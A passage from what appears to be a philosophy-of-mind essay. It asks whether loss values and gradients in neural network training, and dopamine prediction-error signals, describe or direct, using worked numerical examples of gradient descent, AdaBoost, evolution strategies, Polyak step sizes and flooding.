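Autor and colleagues found a larger gap in a follow-up with a weight ratio of 99 to 1. They trained some networks with the class weights and others without, then adjusted the scores of the second group. Over five runs, the average weighted loss for pneumonia was 0.805 for the networks trained with the weights and 0.749 for the others. Without the adjustment, the unweighted networks did worse than the weighted ones. Autor and colleagues think that heavy weighting pushes the scores in the right direction but leaves less to gain from learning to tell the images apart. The weighted loss played no part in training the better networks. The researchers used it only to evaluate them after training, which is a descriptive use of a loss value.

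Some of what goes into the number may have nothing to do with labels. Programmers often add a penalty for large weights in the network, because a network with large weights is more likely to have fitted accidents of its training data. Adding the square of the weight to the loss in the one-weight example gives

(2w − 6)² + w²

At w = 3 the output is exactly 6, as the label requires, but the loss is 9. The lowest loss, 7.2, is at w = 2.4, where the output is 4.8. Caplin and colleagues mention the same effect in statistical models with such penalties, whose predictions lean towards the overall average. A defender of the descriptive reading could apply it to the first term alone, and a programmer can record the two terms separately. But the program minimizes the total, which doesn't measure distance from the label, since it is 9 when the output matches the label exactly.

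### Is it an error or a cost?

Weights and penalties make more sense if the loss was never supposed to measure error alone. In *Loss*, Campolo (2025) traces how the meaning of error changed between nineteenth-century statistics and machine learning. Astronomers who measured a star's position several times got different answers, and an error was the gap between a measurement and the true position, which they didn't know. In machine learning, the data includes the answer. Frank Rosenblatt, who introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1958, came to define error as the difference between the response obtained and the response desired. Campolo sees the word "desired" as a subtle shift from uncertainty about facts to norms of behaviour.

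Whether a loss value reports an error or prescribes a target depends on the task as well as the period. When a network estimates house prices, the label is a fact about a past sale, and the programmer wants the network to output it only because it is true. But if a programmer teaches a chatbot to answer politely, there may be no fact about the world for a polite answer to match.

The word "loss" came into statistics by another route. Campolo finds it in a 1939 paper by the mathematician Abraham Wald, who observed that in industrial production one can often "express the importance of an error in terms of money". Wald went on to found statistical decision theory, which treats estimation and hypothesis testing as ways of choosing what to do. In this theory, as Schneeweiss (2005) describes it in *Abraham Wald*, the loss function W(θ, d) gives the loss from making decision d when the unknown state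 of the world is θ. The risk is the expected loss of a policy for turning data into decisions.

In this framework, a loss function assigns a loss to each decision, and two equally wrong decisions can have very different losses. A factory that accepts a bad batch of ammunition may lose far more than one that scraps a good batch. A statistician may also ignore such differences. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1949) considers simplified loss functions that give 0 for any correct decision and 1 for any wrong one. Of all loss functions, these come closest to simply reporting an error.

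The idea is older than Wald, who supplied the word and the general theory. Neyman (1956), in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher*, credits it to Laplace and then Gauss, and reproduces a passage in which Gauss compares making an observation to a game of chance in which one can only lose. Gauss says that the loss attached to each error is partly up to us. It can't be the error itself, because if positive errors were losses, negative ones would be gains. The function therefore has to be positive for errors in either direction, and Gauss chose the square because it was the simplest. Laplace had used the size of the error without its sign, which Gauss thought no less arbitrary. So Gauss, who helped make squared error standard for astronomical observations, already regarded it as a loss that people had chosen.

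Fisher (1955), in *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction*, objected to attempts to reinterpret significance tests as procedures leading to "decisions" in Wald's sense. His objection has some force for loss functions too. Measuring how wrong an estimate is and deciding how much that matters are different tasks, and they are hard to separate when a loss function combines them in one number.

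Once people have chosen a loss function, the loss value can describe how large a penalty a particular output receives under it. Similarly, a shop chooses its own prices, but the total on a receipt is still correct or incorrect, and a customer can check it by adding up the items. The loss value doesn't show why people chose squared error over absolute error, just as a receipt doesn't show why milk costs what it does.

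It is harder to say whether the loss value describes harm to anyone. Wald's manufacturer could compare an estimated loss with the accounts and discover that the loss function was mistaken, but no patient is harmed when a network misjudges an old X-ray during training. The weight of 0.99 might have been chosen to reflect a medical judgement about missed diagnoses, or only to compensate for the rarity of pneumonia in the data. The loss value would be the same either way, but as a description of harm it would be true in the first case and irrelevant in the second. The philosopher Carrie Figdor holds that error signals in the brain evaluate without describing or directing anything, and the loss value might do the same for a network's output.

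### What could the number be false about?

A representation must be capable of being false. A loss value at first seems not to be, because the loss function defines the loss, so there is no independent "true loss" that the value could fail to match. For example, if the output is 2 and the label is 6, it follows mathematically that the squared error is 16.

The loss value a computer stores can differ from the one the function defines, even when every circuit works, because computers store numbers with limited range and precision. A common 16-bit format cannot hold a finite number above 65,504. If an output misses by 300, the squared error is 90,000, and the program stores it as infinity. If the output misses by 0.0001, the same format rounds the squared error to zero, which should mean perfect agreement. With cross-entropy, a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ should give a loss of about 115, but if the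 program rounds the probability to zero, taking the logarithm makes the loss infinite.

When code has a bug, either the function it computes or the one the programmer meant to write could be taken to define the loss. In the textbook bug that subtracted every label from every output, the computer carried out its instructions correctly and produced a loss of about 7.8. If the code defines the loss, that number was right, and it was wrong only by the standard of the intended function. Anyone who counts it as a false report is therefore taking the standard of correctness from the programmer's intention, or from something else that gives the number its purpose.

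A loss value can more easily be false when it is taken to describe more than the examples it was computed from. Caplin and colleagues trained their networks on batches of 16 X-rays. Only about 1.3% of the images were labeled "pneumonia", so roughly four random batches in five would contain none of them. A useless network might give every X-ray a 1% chance of pneumonia. If every image counts equally, its average loss is 0.010 on a batch without pneumonia and about 0.068 over the whole collection. The 0.010 is correct for the batch but far too low as a description of how the network does on X-rays in general, even though the arithmetic is right.

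Teleosemantics gives some support to the wider reading. The salamander's internal signal is about predators, not the smell that sets it off, because predators explain why the response was useful. Training is similarly useful when it improves a network's outputs on cases outside the batch, so one could argue that the loss value is about those cases and the batch is only the evidence. But a batch average almost never equals the average for the population, so an exact claim about the population would nearly always be false. The content would have to be approximate, something like "about this much loss in general", and it is unclear what would fix how close is close enough. The narrower reading has no such problem, though it limits falsehood to faults in the calculation. (Wrong labels are a separate difficulty, since a correct comparison with a wrong label can be misleading about the patient.)

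A loss value can be wrong even on the narrow reading, but a wrong value is not necessarily a false one. An irregular heartbeat is a malfunction, but it doesn't misrepresent anything. Any number in a program can come out wrong, including an updated weight, which few people would call a false statement. On Millikan's account, whatever uses a description can do its job in the normal way only if the description is true. A stored 15 in place of 16 would therefore be a false report, and not just the result of a fault, only if something in the training run relied on the number being right.

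## Does the training program act on the loss value?

In plain gradient descent, the training program does not rely on the loss value being right. Suppose a fault leaves a loss value of 15 in memory instead of 16 after the one-weight network's first output. The program still moves w from 1 to 1.8, because it computes the gradient as 2 × residual × x, where the residual is −4, and the loss value does not appear in that formula. Without the residual's sign, which squaring removes, the program would have no basis for raising w rather than lowering it.

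Adding 100 to every loss has just as little effect. The loss function becomes (2w − 6)² + 100, so the first loss value is 116 and a perfect output has a loss of 100. The gradient is still −16 because a constant has no slope, and after ten steps w is 2.988, as before.

Both checks are useful for other training methods too. Adding 100 to every loss shows whether a method depends on how high the loss is. Corrupting a single loss value shows whether the method depends on loss values at all, including the differences between them.

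### How the backward pass starts

Programs usually compute gradients by backpropagation, which works backward through the calculation and multiplies the derivatives of its steps. In the one-weight example, the calculation multiplies w by 2, subtracts the label and squares the result. The backward pass starts with the number 1. The derivative of the squaring is 2 × (−4) = −8, the derivative of the subtraction is 1, and the derivative of the multiplication is 2. The product of these four numbers is −16.

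The backward pass starts from 1 because that is the rate at which any quantity, including the loss, changes with respect to itself. PyTorch's *A Gentle Introduction to torch.autograd* (2017), a tutorial for a widely used training library, writes this as dQ/dQ = 1, where Q is the error. In PyTorch's *Source code for torch.autograd*, the function that prepares the backward pass creates an array of ones with the same shape as the loss. A loss of 16 and a loss of 0.0006 therefore both start the backward pass with 1.

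In PyTorch, the optimizer is the part of the library that changes the weights, and it reads the gradient stored with each weight. A programmer can also give it a function that recomputes the loss, but according to *torch.optim.Optimizer.step*, this is "optional for most optimizers". In JAX, another library, the basic command returns the gradient without the loss value, and *The Autodiff Cookbook* introduces a separate command that returns both.

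The PyTorch tutorial says that a network "adjusts its parameters proportionate to the error in its guess". With squared error, the adjustment is proportional to the residual but not to the loss value. In the first step of the example, the residual and the gradient both shrink by 40%, while the loss falls by 64%.

The tutorial's own sample code is a stranger case. Its loss is the sum of the outputs minus the sum of the labels, so the gradient with respect to every output is 1 whatever the labels are. The labels only add a constant, and training on this loss would push the outputs down indefinitely without regard to them. (This does no harm in a demonstration of a single step, and the labels there are random numbers anyway.)

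Training can go well even when the stored loss value is wrong. In a 16-bit format, a miss of 300 can make the stored loss infinite, but the gradient with x = 2 is only 2 × 300 × 2 = 1,200, which fits easily.

So on Millikan's account, the stored 15 is not a false report to anything in the program. In plain gradient descent, the loss value is a by-product of a useful process, much like the sound of a heartbeat. People can learn from loss values, as doctors can from heart sounds, but that does not give the values a role in the process itself.

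### Isn't the gradient the gradient of the loss?

There is an obvious objection. The gradient comes from the loss, so a program that uses the gradient surely uses the loss.

The training program does use the loss function. If the programmer replaced squared error with absolute error, the first gradient would be −2 instead of −16, and training would proceed differently. But the slope of a function at a point does not depend on its height there, so the program can follow the slope without knowing the loss value.

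Mathematically, the gradient does depend on loss values, because a slope describes how the loss at one weight compares with the loss at nearby weights. But backpropagation doesn't compute the loss at those nearby weights. It applies a differentiation rule to each operation, and the rule for squaring needs only the number that was squared.

PyTorch programmers start the backward pass by writing `loss.backward()`. The object called `loss` holds the loss value, but it also leads to a record of the operations that produced the value and the data they need. The backward pass works through that record, although the code can look like an instruction to use the value itself.

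The loss value also correlates with the size of the gradient. If the loss is 16 and x is 2, the gradient must be either 16 or −16. But Shea requires the correlation to help explain how training works, and this one doesn't, because the program computes the gradient from the residual.

### When the value is part of the gradient

Exponential loss functions are an exception. The function eˣ is its own derivative, so the loss value appears in their gradient.

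AdaBoost builds a strong classifier by combining many weak rules, each only slightly better than guessing. The labels are +1 and −1, and an example's score is the weighted sum of the rules' answers. The margin is the label times the score, which is positive if the combined classifier is right. The loss for an example is e to the power of minus the margin.

As Mukherjee, Rudin and Schapire (2011), in *The Rate of Convergence of AdaBoost*, explain, the program gives each example a weight proportional to this loss and then chooses the next weak rule for its performance on the weighted examples. Suppose there are three examples:

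| margin | loss | share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 9% |
| 0 | 1 | 24% |
| −1 | 2.718 | 67% |

The classifier gets the third example wrong, so that example carries two thirds of the total weight when the program chooses the next rule. If the next rule gets the second and third examples right and the first wrong, the program gives it a coefficient of 1.157, and the average loss falls from 1.36 to 0.78. If a fault had halved the third example's loss, that example would have carried only half the total weight, and the program might have picked a different rule. The accuracy of the loss value therefore helps explain why training works here.

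The exception is narrower than it looks, however, because AdaBoost weights examples by an exponential that equals the loss only when no constant has been added to the loss function. Adding 100 wouldn't change the function's derivative, so AdaBoost would still weight the third example by 2.718, even though its loss would be 102.718.

### Training from loss values alone

A program can also do without backpropagation and estimate the gradient from loss values. In the one-weight example, it could try a weight slightly above 1 and another slightly below:

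- At w = 1.1 the output is 2.2 and the loss is 14.44.
- At w = 0.9 the output is 1.8 and the loss is 17.64.

The difference between the two losses is −3.2. Dividing it by 0.2, the difference between the two weights, gives −16, the same gradient as before. The match is exact because the loss is a parabola, but for most functions it is approximate. JAX's documentation uses this method to check backpropagation, and in its example the two results are −0.6890 and −0.6900.

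The program now relies on the loss values. If a fault changed the 14.44 to 18.44, the estimated gradient would be +4, and w would decrease to 0.8 instead of increasing. Adding 100 to both values would still make no difference, because the program uses only the gap between them.

Some optimizers, such as L-BFGS, combine loss values with gradients. L-BFGS can search along a line for a good place to stop. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.lbfgs* contains a formula that estimates where the lowest point lies from the loss and slope at two points. At w = 1, the loss is 16 and the slope is −16. At w = 5.8, where too large a step took the network earlier, the loss is 31.36 and the slope is 22.4. From these values, the formula gives exactly w = 3. It uses the two losses only through their difference, so adding a constant to the loss doesn't change this result either.

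A large language model has billions of weights, so testing them one at a time is impractical. A program can instead shift all the weights at once in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and compare the two losses. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) describes how Malladi and colleagues used this method in 2023 to fine-tune language models, which means training existing models further on a particular task. The method saves memory because the program doesn't store the values a backward pass needs. But the 2025 paper also found that pretraining, the long first phase of training, needs many random changes per update, and that methods with only two loss evaluations are unsuitable for it.

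Evolution strategies test many random changes to a model's weights at each step. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used them to train all the weights of models with up to 8 billion weights. At each step, their program makes 30 copies of the model, changes each copy's weights at random, and scores each copy's answers. It subtracts the average score from each copy's score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. It then multiplies each copy's random changes by that copy's adjusted score, averages the products, multiplies the average by a step size, and adds the result to the original weights.

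The same procedure works on the one-weight network if the score is minus the loss. Suppose three copies have the weights 0.9, 1 and 1.1:

| change | loss | normalized score |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 17.64 | −1.23 |
| 0 | 16 | 0.02 |
| +1 | 14.44 | 1.21 |

The program multiplies the changes by 0.1 before trying them. The average product of change and normalized score is 0.82, so with a step size of 0.05, w rises to about 1.04. Adding 100 to every loss, or doubling every loss, does not change the normalized scores.

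Qiu and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a task in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. They compared it with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning methods that use backpropagation. These are the percentages of correct answers for four of their seven models, with GRPO comparing 30 responses at a time:

| model | before tuning | PPO | GRPO | evolution strategies |
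|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Evolution strategies also did best on the other three models, even though the researchers tuned the settings separately for each reinforcement-learning run and used a single set for all the evolution-strategies runs. Earlier work had used populations of 10,000 or more on far smaller networks. The result shows that a program can train a model of this size from scores alone, without gradients, though one task can't establish that the method is better in general.

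Later work has used the same approach where backpropagation is awkward or has other drawbacks. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) trains models so that their answers to questions are consistent with what they say about their own knowledge. The score depends on how two separate outputs relate, and standard backpropagation cannot calculate a gradient across them because it handles each input independently. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) also weights random changes by normalized scores, and examines how often at least one of several attempts at a mathematics problem is correct. In cases like these, the training program uses the score itself to weight the changes, so the score is more than a by-product of calculating a gradient.

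### Comparing the loss with a stored number

Other methods keep the gradient but use the loss value to decide what to do with it. In 1969 Boris Polyak proposed choosing the step size afresh at every step:

step size = (loss − lowest possible loss) / gradient²

With many weights, the program divides by the sum of the squared gradients. In the one-weight example, the lowest possible loss is 0, so the first step size is 16/256 = 0.0625. The weight moves from 1 to 2, and the loss falls from 16 to 4.

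*Stochastic Polyak Step-size for SGD* (2020) sets out where the formula comes from. If the loss function is convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped, there is an upper limit on how far the next weight can be from the best one. The current weight is 2 away from the best weight, 3, so the squared distance is 4. After a step of size s, the squared distance is at most

4 − 2s × 16 + s² × 256

Polyak's step size makes this limit as small as possible. Here the limit is 3, and the actual squared distance after the step is 1.

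An inaccurate loss value can now cause a bad step. If a fault had turned 16 into 64, the step size would have been 0.25, and w would have jumped to 5, where the loss is 16 again. Adding 100 to every loss also causes a bad step unless somebody adds 100 to the stored lowest loss too. Otherwise, w jumps to 8.25 and the squared error rises to 110.25.

People often don't know the lowest possible loss. *New Results on the Polyak Stepsize* (2025) notes that a reasonable estimate of it still works well. *Revisiting the Polyak step size* (2019) shows that a number known to be below the lowest loss is enough, though it requires some extra updates.

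It is less clear how much the loss value contributes to Polyak's method. In the one-weight example, the formula gives 0.0625 at every step, so a programmer could fix the step size at 0.0625 and ignore the loss. In general, the right step size varies. *New Results on the Polyak Stepsize* says that the method often beats a constant step size in practice, but that its guaranteed speed for smooth convex functions was no better.

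Flooding uses the loss value to decide the direction of the update. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, proposed it for networks that already classify all their training examples correctly. The loss can keep falling after that, because the network can still become more confident, and its performance on new examples may get worse. In flooding, the user picks a level b above zero, and the program minimizes

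|loss − b| + b

When the loss is above b, the program lowers it as usual. When the loss is below b, the program raises it.

Suppose b is 1 and w has reached 2.8, where the loss is 0.16 and the gradient is −1.6. Ordinary gradient descent would raise w to 2.88. Flooding reverses the sign of the gradient, so w falls to 2.72. After two more such steps the loss is 1.20, and w starts to rise again. The loss then goes back and forth around 1.

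The loss value's only effect here is to determine the sign. Losses of 0.16 and 0.9 both reverse the update. If a fault turned 0.16 into 0.5, nothing would change, but if it turned 0.16 into 1.16, the program would move w the wrong way.

Early stopping is an older way to prevent the same problem. A common version measures the loss on examples kept out of training and ends the run when this loss stops improving. Ishida and colleagues object that the best moment to stop depends on chance in each run, such as which examples end up in which batch. They report that flooding did better in their experiments.

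When improvement stalls, some programs take smaller steps instead of stopping. With its default settings, PyTorch's *ReduceLROnPlateau* cuts the step size to a tenth once a chosen measure, often a loss, has gone 11 passes through the data without improving by at least 0.01%. Many other schedules cut the step size at fixed times, regardless of the loss.

### Which numbers describe and which direct?

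Here are the results of applying Millikan's test for descriptions and Shea's test for directives to each method. Both tests assume that the training program has a job, such as finding weights that give good outputs.

| method | what the program takes from the loss value | does it need to be right? (Millikan) | what specific condition does it bring about? (Shea) |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain gradient descent | nothing | no | none |
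| AdaBoost | the example's share of the total loss | yes | a certain weight for that example |
| two evaluations | the difference from the other loss | yes | none without the other loss |
| evolution strategies | how it compares with the other copies' losses | yes | none without the other copies' losses |
| Polyak's step size | how far it is above the lowest loss | yes | a certain step size, given the gradient |
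| flooding | which side of the level it is on | yes, to that extent | none, since the level sets the aim |
| early stopping, plateau schedule | whether it beats the best loss so far | yes, to that extent | none |

The answer may depend on how the program uses the loss value. If the program compares it with a stored level, the loss value describes an error and the stored level prescribes the target. If the loss value itself scales the change in the weights, it may both describe and prescribe. If the program uses only the gradient, the gradient is a better candidate for having content than the loss value.

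Flooding supports the first claim. Shea considers a comparator, a mechanism that takes two inputs and drives behaviour until they match. One input describes the current state because it correlates with that state. The other directs because it correlates with the outcome that the system tends to produce. In flooding, the loss value is the descriptive input and the level is the directive one. Any detector of whether the loss was above 1 would work as well as the loss value, as we would expect if the loss value is a description.

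But a stored loss level is a target only if the program drives the loss toward it. A plateau schedule compares the latest loss with the best so far. That best value is just a record, because nobody wants the program to bring the loss back to it.

Polyak's method is harder to classify because its stored lowest loss both describes the loss function and works as a target, rather like an intention. The stored figure is supposed to be the lowest possible loss, so if somebody enters 1 when the true figure is 0, the mistake is in the number. But the number also determines where training ends up. With 1 stored, w goes from 1 to 1.94, 2.35 and 2.48, and settles at 2.5, where the loss is 1.

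The claim about scaling needs a larger correction, because a loss of 14.44 has no fixed effect in evolution strategies. When the other copies have losses of 16 and 17.64, the program moves the weights toward the copy with a loss of 14.44, but it would move them away if the others had losses of 10 and 12. The normalized score comes closer to having a fixed effect. A copy with a score of 1.21 has always done better than average, so the program always adds some of that copy's random change to the weights.

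The random change supplies the direction of movement, even when the score is normalized. One could therefore compare the score to the strength of a desire, which Shea distinguishes from what the desire is for. This seems right for Polyak's step size, where the gradient determines the direction and the loss value affects only how far to go. It is less convincing for evolution strategies, because a score attached to a particular copy might mean "more of this" in the way that a hen's call means "come here" only because of where she is standing.

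In plain gradient descent, the gradient is the strongest candidate for both describing and directing. A gradient of −16 describes how the loss would change if w changed. With a step size of 0.05, it also directly determines the program's next update, which raises w by 0.8. Its accuracy matters, since with the wrong sign w would fall to 0.2 and the loss would rise to 31.36. An estimate from two loss evaluations, which only measures the slope, would work just as well, so the gradient passes the test for a description. Like the hen's call, it describes one thing and directs another, but it directs a change in w rather than an output of 6.

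The gradient is less of a directive in programs that use momentum, as the PyTorch tutorial does. The program keeps a running total of gradients, multiplying the old total by 0.9 before adding each new gradient, and uses this total to change the weights. In the one-weight example, the second total is 0.9 × (−16) − 9.6 = −24, which takes w from 1.8 to 3. The loss and the gradient are now both zero, but the running total is still −21.6 at the next step, so the program moves w to 4.08.

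## What do error signals in the brain suggest?

The most developed argument that a computed error can both describe and direct is about dopamine, a chemical that some neurons use to signal to others. Many dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. Shea (2012), in *Reward prediction error signals are meta-representational*, argues that this signal describes how far an expectation was from the reward that followed and also directs the brain to correct the expectation. The gradient in plain gradient descent seemed to describe and direct in a similar way, so it matters whether the argument works for the brain and which numbers in a training program it would apply to.

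### One update

A reward prediction error is the value of the reward an animal gets minus the value it expected. Suppose a monkey has learned to expect 0.4 from pressing a lever, on a scale where a full squirt of juice is worth 1. It presses the lever and gets a full squirt, so the error is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The expectation then moves part of the way toward the reward, by an amount that depends on a learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new expectation is

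0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.46

Here are that press and two more, the last of which brings no juice:

| press | expectation | reward | error | new expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.514 |
| 3 | 0.514 | 0 | −0.514 | 0.463 |

*A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (Schultz, 2024) describes this as a loop in which each error changes the expectation and the new expectation changes the next error. If every press brought juice, the expectation would approach 1, the error would approach 0, and learning would stop.

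The idea of prediction error comes from psychology. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces it partly to Leon Kamin's discovery of blocking in rats. Once a rat has fully learned that one cue predicts an outcome, it learns nothing about a second cue added alongside the first. The second cue also comes just before the outcome every time, but the rat already expects the outcome, so there is no error to learn from.

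In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the rule from whole trials to individual moments, in a method called temporal-difference learning. Its error also takes account of what the animal now expects to happen next:

error = reward + γ × value of the next state − value of the current state

The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose it is 0.9, and a monkey has learned that a tone always comes just before juice worth 1. The tone comes without warning, so the value just before it is about 0. When the tone sounds, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

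### What the neurons do

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague published recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons that follow this pattern closely. The monkeys had learned that a cue, such as a flash of light, came about a second before a squirt of juice.

| what happened | firing at the cue | firing when juice was due | errors in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| juice without a cue | no cue | rises | 1 |
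| cue, then juice | rises | no change | 0.9, then 0 |
| cue, then no juice | rises | falls | 0.9, then −1 |

The dopamine neurons responded to a cue that wasn't itself rewarding, and they did not respond to juice that the monkey fully expected. These results didn't fit the view many people had held of dopamine as a pleasure chemical. The neurons also fire at a steady background rate, so they can signal a negative error by firing less.

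Later experiments changed the signal artificially. Dudhabhate and Costa describe an experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate dopamine neurons in rats. Because of the activation, the rats learned about a second cue that blocking would otherwise have kept them from learning about, as expected if the activation stood in for the missing error. Other researchers found that suppressing the neurons acts like a negative error. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons in the 1997 recordings behaved like an error signal, so the match was never complete.

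### Shea's argument

On Shea's account, an error of 0.6 describes the monkey's expectation for pressing the lever as 0.6 below the feedback it has just received. It also directs the brain to raise that expectation in proportion. The signal is therefore a pushmi-pullyu representation, like the hen's call.

Both contents do well on the tests from Millikan and from Shea's later book. The update relies on the signal being correct. If a fault changed the signal from 0.6 to −0.6, the expectation would fall to 0.34, even though the press had turned out better than expected. The signal also produces a specific change in the expectation, and such changes explain why the animal gets better at choosing. The size of the change also depends on the learning rate, which is presumably why the directive content is "in proportion" and not "by 0.06".

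Shea also argues that the signal is a metarepresentation, meaning it represents something about the content of another representation, not just any fact about that representation. *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), a blog post summarising the paper of the same title, illustrates the difference with a price tag. If I say that the tag came out of a dot-matrix printer, I am talking about the tag but not its content, whereas "that's more than I was planning on spending" is about the price it represents.

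The dopamine signal is like the remark about the price. Whether 0.6 is correct depends on what the monkey expected, and the expectation is a representation that a press will bring 0.4 on average. For Shea, a signal is metarepresentational if its correctness depends on the content of another representation in this way, so the monkey doesn't need a concept of an expectation.

### Could the signal just be about juice?

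Joëlle Proust and Peter Carruthers have both resisted similar claims about metacognitive feelings, such as the feeling of being unsure of an answer. These feelings seem to be about one's own thoughts, but both philosophers argue that an animal can have them without representing its own representations. Shea considers a reading of this kind for prediction errors and rejects it.

The dopamine signal can be treated as only a description if there is something in the outside world for it to describe. It can't be describing the amount of juice, because the same amount can produce opposite signals. As Schultz points out, a reward that is better than a low prediction may be worse than a high one. Half a squirt of juice gives an error of 0.1 if the monkey expected 0.4 of a squirt, but −0.3 if it expected 0.8.

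A better candidate is that the signal compares the juice with what the lever has usually delivered, which doesn't depend on what the monkey expects. After enough learning, the expectation will be close to the past average, so the two readings predict similar signals. They predict different signals when the expectation is wrong. Suppose the lever has delivered 0.8 on average, but the monkey's expectation is stuck at 0.4, and the next press brings 0.6. The error is 0.2, which raises the expectation to 0.42, closer to the true average. If the signal had compared the juice with the past average instead, it would have been −0.2, and the expectation would have dropped to 0.38. To correct its expectation, the brain needs a signal that compares the juice with that expectation.

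*Predictive processing and the representation wars* poses a more radical challenge by arguing that error signals concern only conditions close at hand, so we can explain how they work without calling them representations. On this view, teleosemantics can't settle whether they are representations, because it explains what a representation means only once we have decided that something is one.

This objection is harder to answer, and it also applies to training programs. The output and the label are both in the computer's memory when the program subtracts one from the other, so the program doesn't need anything to stand in for something absent. Shea can reply that the monkey's expectation is about juice that had not yet arrived, and that the error signal is about whether this expectation was right. He can add that explaining why the updates help requires mentioning that the size of the signal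 matched the size of the mistake. But a sceptic might accept all of this and still regard the match as a useful correlation between two quantities in the brain. They would then disagree mostly about how much something has to do to count as a representation.

### Figdor's evaluations

In *Shannon + Friston = Content*, Figdor accepts that error signals have content but denies that they represent anything. Her argument is about predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and passes on only what it failed to predict. This saves energy, since a brain that already expects a fire doesn't need a signal that there is smoke. Figdor thinks the resulting error signals are evaluations, a third kind of content alongside descriptions and directives.

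One of her reasons is that direction of fit doesn't suit error signals. A belief is supposed to match the world and is defective when it doesn't, but an error signal is supposed to register that something else has failed to match, so the mismatch isn't a defect in the signal.

Evaluations can also be mistaken, which Figdor calls misevaluation. If the real difference is 0.6, a signal of 0.3 is "optimistic" because it understates the error, and a signal of 0.9 is "pessimistic" because it exaggerates it. In the lever example, these signals would move the expectation to 0.43 or 0.49 instead of 0.46. Similarly, a person whose hand is slightly off course while reaching for a cup may correct too little or too much.

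This may not need a third kind of content, however. Figdor says that a signal is a misevaluation if the difference it encodes isn't the actual difference, which is very close to saying that the signal describes the difference incorrectly. A bathroom scale can also read too high or too low, by a little or a lot, and we usually still take it to be describing a person's weight.

She has three more specific objections to Shea:

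- *Truth is all or nothing.* If the descriptive content is that the expectation is false, then a slight miss and a wild one get the same description, although the brain should respond to them differently. But Shea's content includes how large the difference is, so the two misses get different descriptions.
- *The signal is silent when there is no error.* A representation of whether an expectation is correct ought to occur when it is correct as well, and an error signal does not. But a hen doesn't call when there is no food, and her call can still mean that there is some. In the dopamine recordings, the background firing also continues when a reward is just as expected, so other neurons could treat "no change" as an error of zero.
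- *The brain may ignore the signal.* In predictive coding, the brain gives less weight to errors that it treats as unreliable, such as visual errors in poor light. It may also respond to an error by acting on the world instead of revising a prediction. Figdor finds it hard to make sense of an order that is optional.

The last of these is the most serious, though more so for some signals than others. In the simple learning rule, an error of 0.6 always raises the expectation and has no other effect, which fits a directive to revise the expectation quite well. The brain's wider system of predictions can deal with an error in more than one way, so a directive to revise would be too narrow there.

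### A discrepancy as content

One can also apply Millikan's theory directly to predictive coding. According to predictive coding, the brain contains a hierarchy of models, in which higher models predict the activity of lower ones. A lower model (the producer) sends an error signal to a higher model (the consumer), which uses it to make better predictions. The higher model's updates work because the size of the signal corresponds to the size of the discrepancy between the prediction and the input, so the signal describes that discrepancy. The signal also directs the higher model to reduce future errors by changing either its assumptions or the world.

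This gives us an answer to Figdor, which is that a mismatch can itself be what a signal is supposed to match. Figdor worries that this would require us to treat discrepancies as a strange new kind of object, but we can say that one sister is ten centimetres taller than the other without supposing that the ten centimetres exist separately from the sisters.

The account differs from Shea's in what the signal is about. In the lever example, one number, 0.4, is both the brain's standing estimate and its prediction for the next press. A model in a predictive hierarchy, by contrast, may hold many assumptions about what causes what, any of which could have led to a bad prediction. The error signal indicates only how far off the prediction was, not which assumption was wrong. Training a neural network raises the same difficulty, because the residual alone doesn't show how much each weight contributed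 to a poor output.

The broader directive also passes a test that Shea's narrower one fails. Ward (2026) argues in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* that a state that shapes behaviour is a directive representation only if it can bring about its outcome through different behaviours. For example, a brain state that leads a monkey to grasp an object represents grasping if it can produce different finger movements for different objects. A motor neuron that makes one muscle contract just triggers the contraction, much as a heart makes blood flow.

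By this standard, Shea's signal looks like a trigger. With a fixed learning rate, an error of 0.6 raises the expectation by 0.06 and can't raise it any other way. A signal that leads a brain to reduce its errors, sometimes by revising a model and sometimes by turning on a light, is a much better candidate for a directive. Figdor counts this flexibility against a directive reading, whereas Ward requires it. Ward's view seems more plausible here, because people often give instructions without specifying how to carry them out. But the signal would then be a general instruction to reduce errors, which is not the one that Shea proposed.

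Ward thinks researchers should attribute directive content much more sparingly. Shea's 2018 definition requires only that producing a specific outcome explains the system's success, and does not require flexibility. In plain gradient descent, a given gradient and step size produce only one change in a weight, so anyone who says that the gradient directs that change has to side with Shea against Ward.

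### Do errors give other states their content?

In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner (2022) considers what errors do for other representations. Suppose a bird has an internal state that makes it snap at flies. In the past, the state has gone along with houseflies, flies, prey, and small dark moving specks. Each of these also went along with getting fed, so the bird's history doesn't obviously settle which one the state represents. If it represents small dark moving specks, the bird is hardly ever wrong, and we need a reason to say it represents flies instead.

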